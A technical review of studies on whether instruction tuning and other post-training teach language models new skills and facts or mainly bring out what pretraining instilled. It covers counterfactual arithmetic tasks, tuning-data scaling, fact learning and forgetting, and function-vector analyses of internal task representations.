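If a tuned model's abilities depend on what pretraining made familiar, it should struggle when someone changes a rule that texts usually take for granted. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 such tests, called counterfactual tasks. Each has an ordinary version and an altered one that needs the same general procedure.

One test is adding two-digit numbers in base 9. There, 27 + 35 is 63, because 7 and 5 make twelve, which is one nine with three left over. A system that has learned how carrying works should only need to be told the base. To check separately that the models understood the instruction, Wu and colleagues asked them which number comes next. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly in base 9.

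Its accuracy at addition, when prompted to work step by step, was as follows.

| Examples in the prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 79.7% | 99.9% | 68.4% | 70.6% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which fits the idea that familiarity matters. But for an unfamiliar task, a description was not enough to replace examples. Although GPT-4 was already a tuned model, it reached only 38.6% on base-9 addition with a correct description, compared with 88.4% with 16 examples.

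Wu and colleagues emphasise that a gap remained in base 9 even with 16 examples, and that the gains were levelling off. But base 9 has more than 5,000 possible sums of two two-digit numbers, so 16 examples can't have supplied the answers. The model must have been applying some general procedure. The examples included worked steps, which may have taught part of the procedure as well as prompting the model to use it.

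Altering other tasks caused similar drops. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting what a program would do fell from 73.5% to 24.8% when the program was in a Python-like language whose lists start at position 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy at judging whether chess openings were legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6% when the knights and bishops were swapped, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, models that did better on the ordinary version of a task generally did better on the altered one too. This suggests that some of the skill carries over, and Wu and colleagues don't conclude that models only recite. They also point out that the altered tasks may be slightly harder in themselves (sums in base 9 have more digits on average), and that nobody knows how often each altered rule appeared in pretraining.

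Newer models have closed much of this gap. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in a set that used bases other than ten. However, o1-mini and a DeepSeek model struggled in another experiment that used unfamiliar notation. DeepSeek's R1 also needed no examples for the altered scenarios of *Absurd World*.

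*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes a response that shows one way reasoning models handle uncommon tasks. The prompt, from Wu and colleagues, asks the model to add 66 and 50 in base 7. The model converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts that back to 146 in base 7, which is correct. Each step is familiar, and the model combines them to solve a sum it may never have seen. Pretraining plainly matters here, but it doesn't limit the model to tasks that were common in its pretraining data.

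A low score on one attempt is also poor evidence that a model can't do a task. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of up to ten digits and 32 attempts at each problem. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ widely in how many problems they solved at least once.

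### From tuned models to limits on inference

The researchers who tuned the 90 models drew a much broader conclusion from their results. They cite a survey that found no evidence that base models do more than extrapolate from pretraining data. Since tuned models' scores track those of base models, they infer that tuned models have the same limit. They write that such extrapolation is powerful but remains "limited to extending existing patterns rather than enabling truly novel inference steps", and that fears of an existential threat from language models are therefore overstated.

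Each step in this inference is weak. A lack of evidence that base models can do more does not show that they can't, and even if they can't, the correlation would not show that tuned models share that limit. The researchers also don't say how to tell a novel inference from an extended pattern. Converting to base ten and back extends familiar patterns, but so does much of mathematics, where every step of a new proof may be well known.

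The conclusion no longer holds for language models in general. In 2026, AI systems settled famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and pretraining text could not have contained the answers.

Berti and colleagues question the relevance of Lu and colleagues' work because newer models are much better, and cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 96.4% on GSM8K. But newer models also differ in their pretraining and other later training, so their scores don't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. On the six tasks least like its tuning data, a few examples helped the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 at least as much as tuning did. That tuning took about eight hours on one graphics processor, so the result is weak evidence about post-training that runs for days on a large cluster, as Olmo 3's did.

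## The view that further training adds knowledge and skill

The main evidence that tuning adds skill is that scores on tests with right answers usually keep rising as the tuning data grow. If tuning only brought out what a base model could already do, a few hundred examples should work nearly as well as many thousands. Zhou and colleagues saw that pattern when ChatGPT rated their models' answers, but ratings reward tone and layout as well as correctness. Evidence about new facts is separate, because a better mathematics score may come from better use of existing abilities, while a model can't have learned from pretraining about an event that happened afterwards.

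### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one kind of task at a time. They used 100 examples, then 500, then more, until each training set ran out. On every task, accuracy $P$ roughly followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}.$$

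Doubling the data multiplies the score by $2^{1/b}$, so a larger $b$ means a slower rise. For Llama 3 8B, the fitted values of $a$ and $b$ give these scores:

| Task | $b$ | Gain from doubling the data | Score at 100 examples | Score at full training set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.66 | 9.5% | 36 | 62 (7,500 examples) |
| Questions that combine two facts | 7.77 | 9.3% | 21 | 32 (2,700) |
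| Programming | 23.43 | 3.0% | 33 | 40 (10,000) |
| Precise instructions, similar training data | 11.90 | 6.0% | 46 | 64 (5,000) |
| Precise instructions, general training data | 21.12 | 3.3% | 38 | 49 (15,000) |

The exact form of the law is doubtful. It predicts a score of zero for an untuned model and a mathematics score above 100% beyond about 280,000 examples, and each curve is fitted to only a handful of points. But the scores did keep rising, and a similar trend appeared on a private set of newer mathematics problems, so leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation.

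The base model still mattered a great deal, and models that started ahead on a task stayed ahead. With all 7,500 mathematics examples, the fitted scores were 62 for Llama 3 8B, 49 for Mistral 7B and 22 for Llama 2 7B.

To separate style from reasoning, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the mistakes in wrong answers. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 training examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic continued to fall. They also report that reasoning errors tracked the total number of mistakes almost perfectly, with an $r^2$ of 0.98 on mathematics. This correlation is weaker evidence, because GPT-4o read only wrong answers, and a wrong answer in the right format nearly always contains a mistake in reasoning or calculation.

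Later work with reinforcement learning found a similar division. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that a little supervised tuning taught a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model the form of a solution, and that its reasoning improved during the reinforcement learning that followed.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether preference ratings can detect skill. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o, judging with the prompt from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's only 0.24% of the time. On questions that combine two facts, the judge did favour the more accurate model. A judge can therefore miss a threefold difference in accuracy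 when the less accurate model writes more like a chatbot. This weakens the rating-based evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

None of this proves that the tuned models had new abilities. Raghavendra and colleagues tested every model zero-shot and don't report how the base models did with demonstrations, which might have produced part of the same gain. They also acknowledge that tuning may have taught the models to apply reasoning they already had.

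### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. A transformer's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers $h$. The output layer, a matrix $W$, then turns $h$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues froze the rest of the base model and trained only a correction to this matrix, so that the scores became

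$$(W + \Delta W)\,h.$$

They trained $\Delta W$ to match the next-token probabilities of the developer's tuned version. The correction can make the model open with "To find" instead of a heading, but it can't change how the earlier layers process the text. Any improvement it brings is superficial by their definition.

The table gives mathematics accuracy for each version, followed by the share of the tuned model's improvement that the new output layer recovered. Safety here means giving fewer extremely harmful answers.

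| Base model | Base | New output layer | Fully tuned | Share of gain, mathematics | Share, safety | Share, truthfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% | 100% | 94% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% | 100% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 25% | 93% | 74% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 38% | 100% | 74% |

One problem asks for the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it correctly worked out the subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The tuned model gave the right total, $694.

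So a change of style can itself improve reasoning. Once the answer opens with "To find the total cost", the model writes out steps and can use each one in the next. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to a better ability to reason and integrate context. That is plausible, but one addition error doesn't show that the base model couldn't add.

Much of tuning's effect may lie in the layers they froze. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, compared more than 1,000 tuned models and found that weight changes in the middle layers correlated most strongly with better performance. Still, those changes could either add a skill or make an existing one easier to use.

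### How much information a good score needs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer both studies using their measure of task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. In reply to Raghavendra and colleagues, they distinguish a good score from the best possible one. A program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of one photograph in a standard image collection, was enough for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to score 78.4% on GSM8K, and much longer programs did little better. A strong score needed very little information, though the last few points may need far more.

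Even the whole improvement in mathematics that Raghavendra and colleagues measured involves little information by this standard. An extended GSM8K training set is only about 4 megabytes, compared with terabytes of pretraining data.

With this reply, no curve of scores against data could refute the hypothesis, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program or how high a score must be. Someone who thinks tuning adds skill can accept all their measurements and still say that the skill is in those 4 megabytes.

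The reply to Chen and colleagues is more decisive. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues retrained only the output layer of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate, and other methods got higher scores with far less information. An output layer is large (about 131 million weights in Llama 2 7B), but changing it gives little control over the computation that comes before. The part of the mathematics gain that Chen and colleagues couldn't recover therefore shows the limits of retraining one layer, and is weak evidence of how much the base model had left to learn.

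### Elicitation that repays scale

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on post-training for open models, takes a middle position in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He thinks post-training mostly extracts and amplifies useful behaviour already in the base model, but he rejects the conclusion that a small amount of training on style is enough. He compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which a team starts with a new chassis and engine and then spends the year improving the aerodynamics. These improvements take a lot of work, but they can make the car much faster without a new engine.

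Lambert's example is OLMoE, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two releases "without touching the majority of pretraining". But Lambert counts the last, high-quality part of pretraining as post-training. If that part changed too, some of the 13-point gain may come from new material in its training data.

Lambert accepts that Raghavendra and colleagues showed that post-training can teach new skills. But it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new, and Lambert thinks it is often safer to assume that the model encountered it in pretraining. The main counterexample Lambert considers is OpenMathInstruct 2, a collection of up to 14.3 million mathematics examples. Scores kept improving as the collection grew, but most of the gain came early, which Lambert interprets as elicitation. Diminishing returns don't settle this, since someone learning a new subject also tends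 to improve fastest at the start. Lambert's better argument is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can beat supervised training on millions of solutions.

### Learning new facts

Facts are easier to classify as new. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on short questions about places, people and works. They asked each question with ten different sets of demonstrations, each time collecting the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly, and about 36% of the facts were unknown.

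They then tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the known ones much faster. At its best point on other questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. With 50 passes it learned them all, but it also began to get questions wrong that it could have answered before. Gekhman and colleagues call these errors hallucinations, and a simple formula predicts accuracy on questions outside the training set quite well:

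$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

$k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. A model that has learned a training set of only known facts would score 44.2%, and one that has learned a training set of only unknown facts would score 28.6%. Learning unknown facts also lowered scores on kinds of question that weren't in the training data, though the coefficient for unknown facts was smaller there, at −3.0.

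Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" helped. When half the training facts were unknown, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% as training went on. The relabelled version answered only 56–59% of the questions, but it got 61.8% of those right, and longer training didn't lower that figure.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining, but also found that tuning teaches more than style. On facts that the base model got right only some of the time, accuracy reached 69.9% after training on other facts of that kind, compared with 60.1% after training on facts it always got right. The format was the same in both cases, so the choice of facts affected how well the model could retrieve what it knew.

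Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the damage in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They also showed that supervised tuning can add many facts. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights learned about 95% of 8,000 unknown facts, but its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. When they trained it only on known facts, that accuracy stayed near 96%.

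Most of this loss was avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then added a penalty during later training for output probabilities that moved away from the copy's, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF. The model still learned nearly as many new facts, and its accuracy on the other known facts ended at about 91%.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested why the damage occurs. Gekhman and colleagues, among others, suspected that training on unknown facts teaches a model a general habit of answering without knowing. Kaplan and colleagues made up places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. The model learned both kinds completely, up to a million facts. With a million realistic names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points,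 but with random identifiers it never fell by more than 4. A general habit of guessing should have done similar harm in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere mainly with facts about similar-looking things. The experiment used only one kind of question, so it doesn't fully explain why Gekhman and colleagues also found damage on unrelated questions.

#### Putting a new fact to use

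Reciting a fact is easier than reasoning with it. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that occurred after Llama 3 8B's knowledge cutoff and wrote two questions about each. One asked for the fact, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other needed a further step, such as naming that artist's father. They compared the base model with a version they had first tuned on older questions that combine two facts. Accuracy on the two-step questions was as follows.

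| Model | No new information | Tuned on the events | Event placed in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Tuned on older two-step questions | 27% | 55% | 71% |

The earlier tuning contained none of the news, but it made both versions of the new information more useful. Some of the improvement came from general practice at answering questions, since a version tuned on LIMA's examples scored 48% with the event in the prompt. The further rise from 48% to 71% is good evidence that specific practice at combining facts carries over to facts the model has only just been given. But the test is small, and the tuned model already answered 32% of the simple questions before seeing any of the events, so either some answers were easy to guess or the training data included information from after the cutoff.

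#### What ordinary instruction data fail to add

Most instruction tuning isn't meant to teach facts, and it seems to teach them poorly. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 models tuned on open conversational data either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The models tuned with LoRA differed from the base model mainly in how they began each sentence, and using 52 or 326 times as much data barely improved their answers.

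Full tuning changed the models more, but often for the worse. Models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples gave more factual and useful answers than models fully tuned on 326 times as much data. They even did better on medical questions than models fully tuned on 52,000 medical examples. When fully tuned models made things up, the wrong details often came from similar examples in the tuning data.

These comparisons change the method and the amount of data together, so they don't show that extra data caused the harm. Ghosh and colleagues also caution that their results concern instruction tuning on open datasets, and that other data may improve a model's abilities. That makes their results easier to reconcile with the rising mathematics scores, which came from full tuning on worked solutions. Meta's tuned version of Llama 2 7B beat every version that Ghosh and colleagues made, which they attribute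 to RLHF or better instruction data, but they could not separate the two.

Models also lose some known facts in ordinary instruction tuning. Kaplan and colleagues tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples. Its answers did better with an automatic judge, but its accuracy on a set of known facts ended at 79.5%, down from the base model's 82.0%. With the penalty for moving away from the saved copy, accuracy rose to 85.2% and the answers did at least as well with the judge. Another remedy, described in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), is to rewrite the factual parts of instruction-tuning responses to match what the base model already knows.

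### Questions gained and questions lost

Tuning may improve some answers and damage others, and an average score can conceal both. If a model's score rises from 60% to 65%, it may have gained correct answers on 5% of the questions and lost none, or gained them on 20% and lost them on 15%. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared answers question by question for nearly 30 pairs of models, each a model before and after a stage of training.

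On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are luck. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, then on questions with $k$ options it makes one lucky guess for every $k-1$ wrong answers. With accuracy $a$ before training and $a'$ after, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance as

$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a'),$$

and subtract it from the observed share. They make a matching correction for questions that go from wrong to right.

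The correction is probably too small. A model that knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest would score 70%. If it took the test again with fresh guesses, 7.5% of the questions would go from right to wrong, and another 7.5% from wrong to right. The formula subtracts only 3 percentage points from each figure, because it treats the questions a model doesn't know the first time as unrelated to those it doesn't know the second time. An unchanged model could therefore seem to have forgotten the answers to 4.5% of the questions and learned the answers to another 4.5%.

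Harmon and colleagues call a change low if it affects less than 10% of questions, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that. They group supervised and reinforcement training for reasoning together because the two had similar effects.

| Stage of training | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More pretraining on code or mathematics | Low | Low to moderate |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Moderate, most in mathematics | Low to moderate, worst for culture and general knowledge |
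| Reasoning training of a base model | Moderate to high, most in mathematics and logic | Mostly low, but moderate for knowledge and high for culture |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low, except for large gains in written-out mathematics | Low |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Varies by model | Varies by model |

Larger models generally lost fewer answers. In the last group, models trained on a broad mixture tended to gain more and lose less than those trained narrowly on code, but no single factor explained the results.

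A model's answers can change without its knowledge changing. Harmon and colleagues think that much of the improvement in base models came from better instruction following, and the base and tuned models were also given different prompts. Apparent losses of knowledge can also come from the format of the answer. Some models trained on code gave a numerical answer when the test required the letter of an option, and others put the answer inside a Python program. Harmon and colleagues used another language model as a grader to allow for this, but they acknowledge that a model may still have knowledge that it no longer produces when asked.

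## Whether descriptions and examples use the same parts of the model

If following instructions is in-context learning triggered by a description instead of examples, then describing a task and giving examples of it should put the model into much the same internal state. Test scores can't show whether this happens, so researchers have recorded the internal activations of models as they process each kind of prompt, and have changed those activations to see how the answer changes.

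### Function vectors

For each token in the prompt, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and every layer adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}.$$

Here $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Only the heads move information between tokens, so the examples in a prompt can affect the answer only through the heads.

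Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry this information. For a task such as giving a word's opposite, they ran a model on prompts with worked examples and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task, and replaced one head's output $a$ with its average $\bar a$ from the intact prompts. The head's score is how much this helps:

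$$p(\text{correct} \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar a) - p(\text{correct} \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

They averaged each head's scores over many tasks and kept the highest-scoring heads, 10 of the 448 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task.

To test a vector, they added it to the hidden state about a third of the way through the layers, using a prompt with a new word and no examples. On six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. They counted only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so these figures measure how much of the examples' effect the vector reproduces.

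The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J was given "When I think of the word [word], it usually means", it continued with the opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it. A function vector is an average over many prompts, so it can't contain the answer to a particular question. Todd and colleagues also found that adding the vector in the late layers had little effect, which suggests that it triggers processing in the layers after the one where it is added.

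### Vectors from instructions

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the method to instructions. They tested 12 models with 1 to 8 billion weights on 50 datasets of simple tasks, such as translating a word, putting a verb in the past tense or picking the fruit from a list. For each task, they had a much larger Llama model write a few hundred descriptions, then kept the five that worked best for each model.

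An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so the researchers replaced it with uninformative text of about the same length and probability: a string of random tokens, a fragment of Wikipedia or an instruction for another task. For example, a model might get "The adult cattle egret" in place of "Create an opposing term". They then scored the heads as before and built each vector from the top 20.

In the best models, function vectors from instructions raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Davidson and colleagues had not expected this, because people can describe a task in many ways and instructions might therefore have produced a representation too diffuse to extract from a few heads.

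The vectors were still much less effective than real prompts, as a comparison with the accuracies below shows.

| Model | Question alone | Ten examples | Average of five best instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 12.8% | 74.0% | 58.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 6.9% | 80.4% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 12.8% | 82.1% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 7.7% | 84.6% | 85.1% |
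| OLMo 2 7B, base | 16.9% | 72.9% | 82.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B, tuned | 14.7% | 77.4% | 83.6% |

The base models did surprisingly well with descriptions, and the OLMo 2 base model did better with them than with ten examples. This must be partly because the descriptions were the best of hundreds of wordings. But for tasks this simple, models can clearly use a description without tuning.

### Mostly different heads

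Descriptions and examples mostly relied on different attention heads, which suggests that they start different processes. The top 20 heads for each kind of prompt had 7 in common in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B.

That is still far more than expected by chance. Llama 3.2 3B has 672 heads and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024, so two random sets of 20 would share, on average, about 0.6 heads in the first model and 0.4 in the second.

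Instruction tuning didn't change the number of heads that descriptions and examples shared, which was 7 in the smaller model and 4 in the larger. If tuning had taught a model to process descriptions with the parts it already used for examples, that number should have risen. Tuning also didn't make the outputs of the shared heads any more alike for the two kinds of prompt. The heads that mattered only for instructions were on average several layers deeper than the heads for examples in the base models, but at almost the same depth in the tuned models. Davidson and colleagues conclude that post-training seems to create an alternative mechanism for working out the task.

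The cutoff of 20 heads may exaggerate the separation. In the base and tuned versions of these two models, the top 20 heads for examples had average scores 2.2 to 4.8 times as high as the top 20 for instructions. The mechanism seems to be spread over more heads when the prompt is an instruction, so the top 20 include less of it. The rest might overlap with the heads for examples more or less than those 20 do.

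Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone, which could mean that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from adding a larger vector.

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed function vectors, choosing the heads with one kind of prompt, instructions or examples, and recording their outputs on the other. These all did worse than ordinary function vectors, but the drop in performance was usually smaller when the heads were chosen with instructions and recorded on examples. They take this as a sign that learning from examples is the more basic ability, and that following instructions uses heads that play a minor part in learning from examples.

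The head scores they use to explain this asymmetry are less convincing, because the asymmetry reverses when scores are measured against the best heads for each kind of prompt. On prompts with examples, the heads chosen with instructions scored 16–25% as high as the heads chosen with examples. On prompts with instructions, the heads chosen with examples scored 28–50% as high as those chosen with instructions.

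### What the base model can already use

Function vectors from instructions worked better in tuned models than in base models. But when Davidson and colleagues added the vector from a tuned model to the corresponding base model, three of the five base models did nearly as well as the tuned model had. In the other two, the Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights, the vectors had little effect or slightly worsened performance.

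Tuning appears to build a separate route from a description to a task, which is evidence against the idea that it only gives the model a new way to start in-context learning. But the base model can already use what that route produces, which fits the broader claim that tuning brings out existing abilities. The transfer test couldn't have revealed a new ability, though, because base models can do most of these tasks when given examples.

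OLMo 2's developers released a version from each stage of training, which shows when the change happens. Vectors from instructions were weakest in the base model, stronger after supervised tuning and stronger again after DPO, while the final stage of reinforcement learning made hardly any difference. Vectors from examples worked in all four versions. However, accuracy with real instructions barely changed. It was 82.4% for the base model, 83.9% after supervised tuning, 83.2% after DPO and 83.6% after reinforcement learning. Tuning made the task easier to extract from 20 heads without making the model noticeably better at it, so the strength of a function vector is a poor measure of how well a model follows instructions.

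In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) took the hidden state at the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop, and copied it into a prompt that had only a filler token before the question. They call this hidden state an instruction vector. It comes from an earlier point than a function vector, which is taken from the last token of the whole prompt, after the model has processed the question. In some of their tests, the same question had two possible instructions, for example to give an adjective's comparative form or its opposite.

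The copied state moved the right answer up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model had therefore formed a usable summary of the task before it reached the question. In a two-sentence instruction, with the first sentence about whether an animal can fly and the second about answering "yes" or "no", the first full stop seemed to matter more than the second.

Copying the states from two layers at once helped more than the combined gains from copying each alone. Heads might also work together this way, and the scoring procedure for function vectors could miss heads that work only in combination, because it changes one head at a time. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested whole layers, so their result doesn't show that this happens with heads.

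Base models form these summaries too. In both the base and tuned versions of OLMo 2, a simple classifier could tell from the hidden state which task an instruction described, with over 98% accuracy across 200 rewordings of each. But as *Beyond Prediction* (2026) points out, finding task information in a hidden state doesn't show which parts of the task the model has recovered. The classifier might succeed just by detecting that an instruction mentions opposites.

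Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced how information moved through the 1-billion-weight models and found that different instructions activated similar heads in the first layers and different ones later. They infer that an instruction vector selects the pathway that will process the question. They also say that a base model's vectors lack this ability until instruction tuning adds it.

That is hard to reconcile with the transfer results, in which the OLMo 2 base model did respond to a vector from its tuned version. Both could be true if tuning mainly changes the vector and not the later layers that respond to it. But the 7-billion-weight base model got 82.4% of simple tasks right from well-chosen descriptions, so a model of that size must already have some way of selecting the right processing before tuning.

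### Other definitions of a task representation

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) uses a different definition and finds more in common between the two kinds of prompt. It looks for heads whose output describes the task when converted into words from the model's vocabulary. These "lexical task heads" are active with both descriptions and examples, and they trigger other heads that retrieve the answer. Across 17 tasks, they account for 10% to 90% of performance.

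The same study links bad prompts to weak activation of these heads. Sometimes a prompt also activates a competing task, which weakens the signal for the right one. This resembles the Bayesian account of in-context learning.

This may be compatible with Davidson and colleagues' results. They ranked heads by their average effect over all tasks, so a head that matters for only one or two would rarely reach the top 20, even if both descriptions and examples used it. They also found that the heads shared by descriptions and examples tended to be in later layers, and that the outputs of shared heads became more alike with depth. The processing of descriptions and examples may therefore start in different heads and converge before the model answers. Where the lexical heads account for only 10% of performance, descriptions and examples could also rely largely on separate mechanisms.

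Another approach is to use the whole hidden state, called a task vector, instead of choosing particular heads. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) contrasts this approach with function vectors. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that task vectors and function vectors from examples behave alike in Qwen3 models, and that both are mostly active at the colon just before an answer. But the paper's attempts to use function vectors zero-shot in Gemma 3, a family of Google models, failed. The method can evidently fail in a model that does learn from examples, so failing to find a shared vector is weak evidence that no shared representation exists. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about their own result.

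The tasks also differ greatly from ordinary use of an assistant. Most have one-word answers, and Davidson and colleagues left out six classification datasets because the written instructions often didn't specify the form of the answer. The excluded tasks are the ones where we would expect examples to provide something that a description lacks. Nobody has shown that a model represents a request for an essay or a long proof with anything as compact as one vector.

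### What tuning changes in the network

If tuning does build a separate route for descriptions, part of it is probably a stronger response to the words that state the task. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, compared LLaMA and Mistral base models with tuned versions. They estimated how much the probability of each word in a response would fall if they removed a given word from the prompt. In one example, which asked for the tone of an email, both LLaMA and its tuned version, Vicuna, began by repeating the email. Only Vicuna went on to analyse it, and the instruction influenced words throughout its response.

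They turned this into a score that is higher when a word in the prompt influences more of the response. On three sets of requests, instruction words scored 1.13, 1.56 and 1.34 in Vicuna, against 0.94, 1.27 and 1.18 in LLaMA. Vicuna's scores were also higher when it followed the instruction than when it didn't. The comparison doesn't show whether the greater influence of instruction words leads a model to follow the instruction, or the other way around. Each model was scored on its own responses, and the instruction would naturally have less influence on an off-topic response.

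Wu and colleagues found that instruction tuning made associations between instruction verbs and other words more common in Vicuna's attention heads, especially in the lower and middle layers. Associations with ordinary verbs did not increase similarly. They also found that more of the concepts in the feed-forward networks suited tasks such as writing, coding and mathematics, which they describe as a slight rotation of pretrained knowledge towards what users ask for.

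*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared each layer of base and supervised-tuned models, using Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Tuning changed the last layers most. In the largest model, the similarity between the base and tuned hidden states stayed above 0.98 (1 means the same structure) for the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94.

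The layers that change most may not be the most important. Training small sets of added weights in only some of the layers usually worked best when those layers were in the middle. Training only the upper-middle fifth of the layers in the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 produced a score of 37.5% on school mathematics, compared with 28% for training all of them. Training only the top fifth in the 1-billion-weight model produced 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. These results agree with Harada and colleagues' finding about the middle layers, and help explain why Chen and colleagues recovered only part of the gain in mathematics by retraining the output layer.

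Something other than ability probably lowered the mathematics scores, because the 32-billion-weight model's best score was 32%, below the 7-billion-weight model's best. Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between base and tuned models to look for a causal effect, but in the example they give, the MMLU score changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

The most direct support for the idea that tuning leaves the underlying abilities alone comes from much smaller models. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small transformers to count letters in a string. In one version, almost all the counting examples were about the letter *a*. They then tuned the model to count *b*, using strings in which *b* always appeared once more than *a*, so the model could get every training answer right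 by counting *a* and adding one.

The model seems to have learned roughly this shortcut, since it did badly on strings where the shortcut didn't work. When the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, the model could count *a* again and got worse at the new task. They call the small addition a wrapper around a still-intact ability. When *b* had been common in pretraining, the tuned model mostly avoided the shortcut, as long as some training strings broke the pattern.

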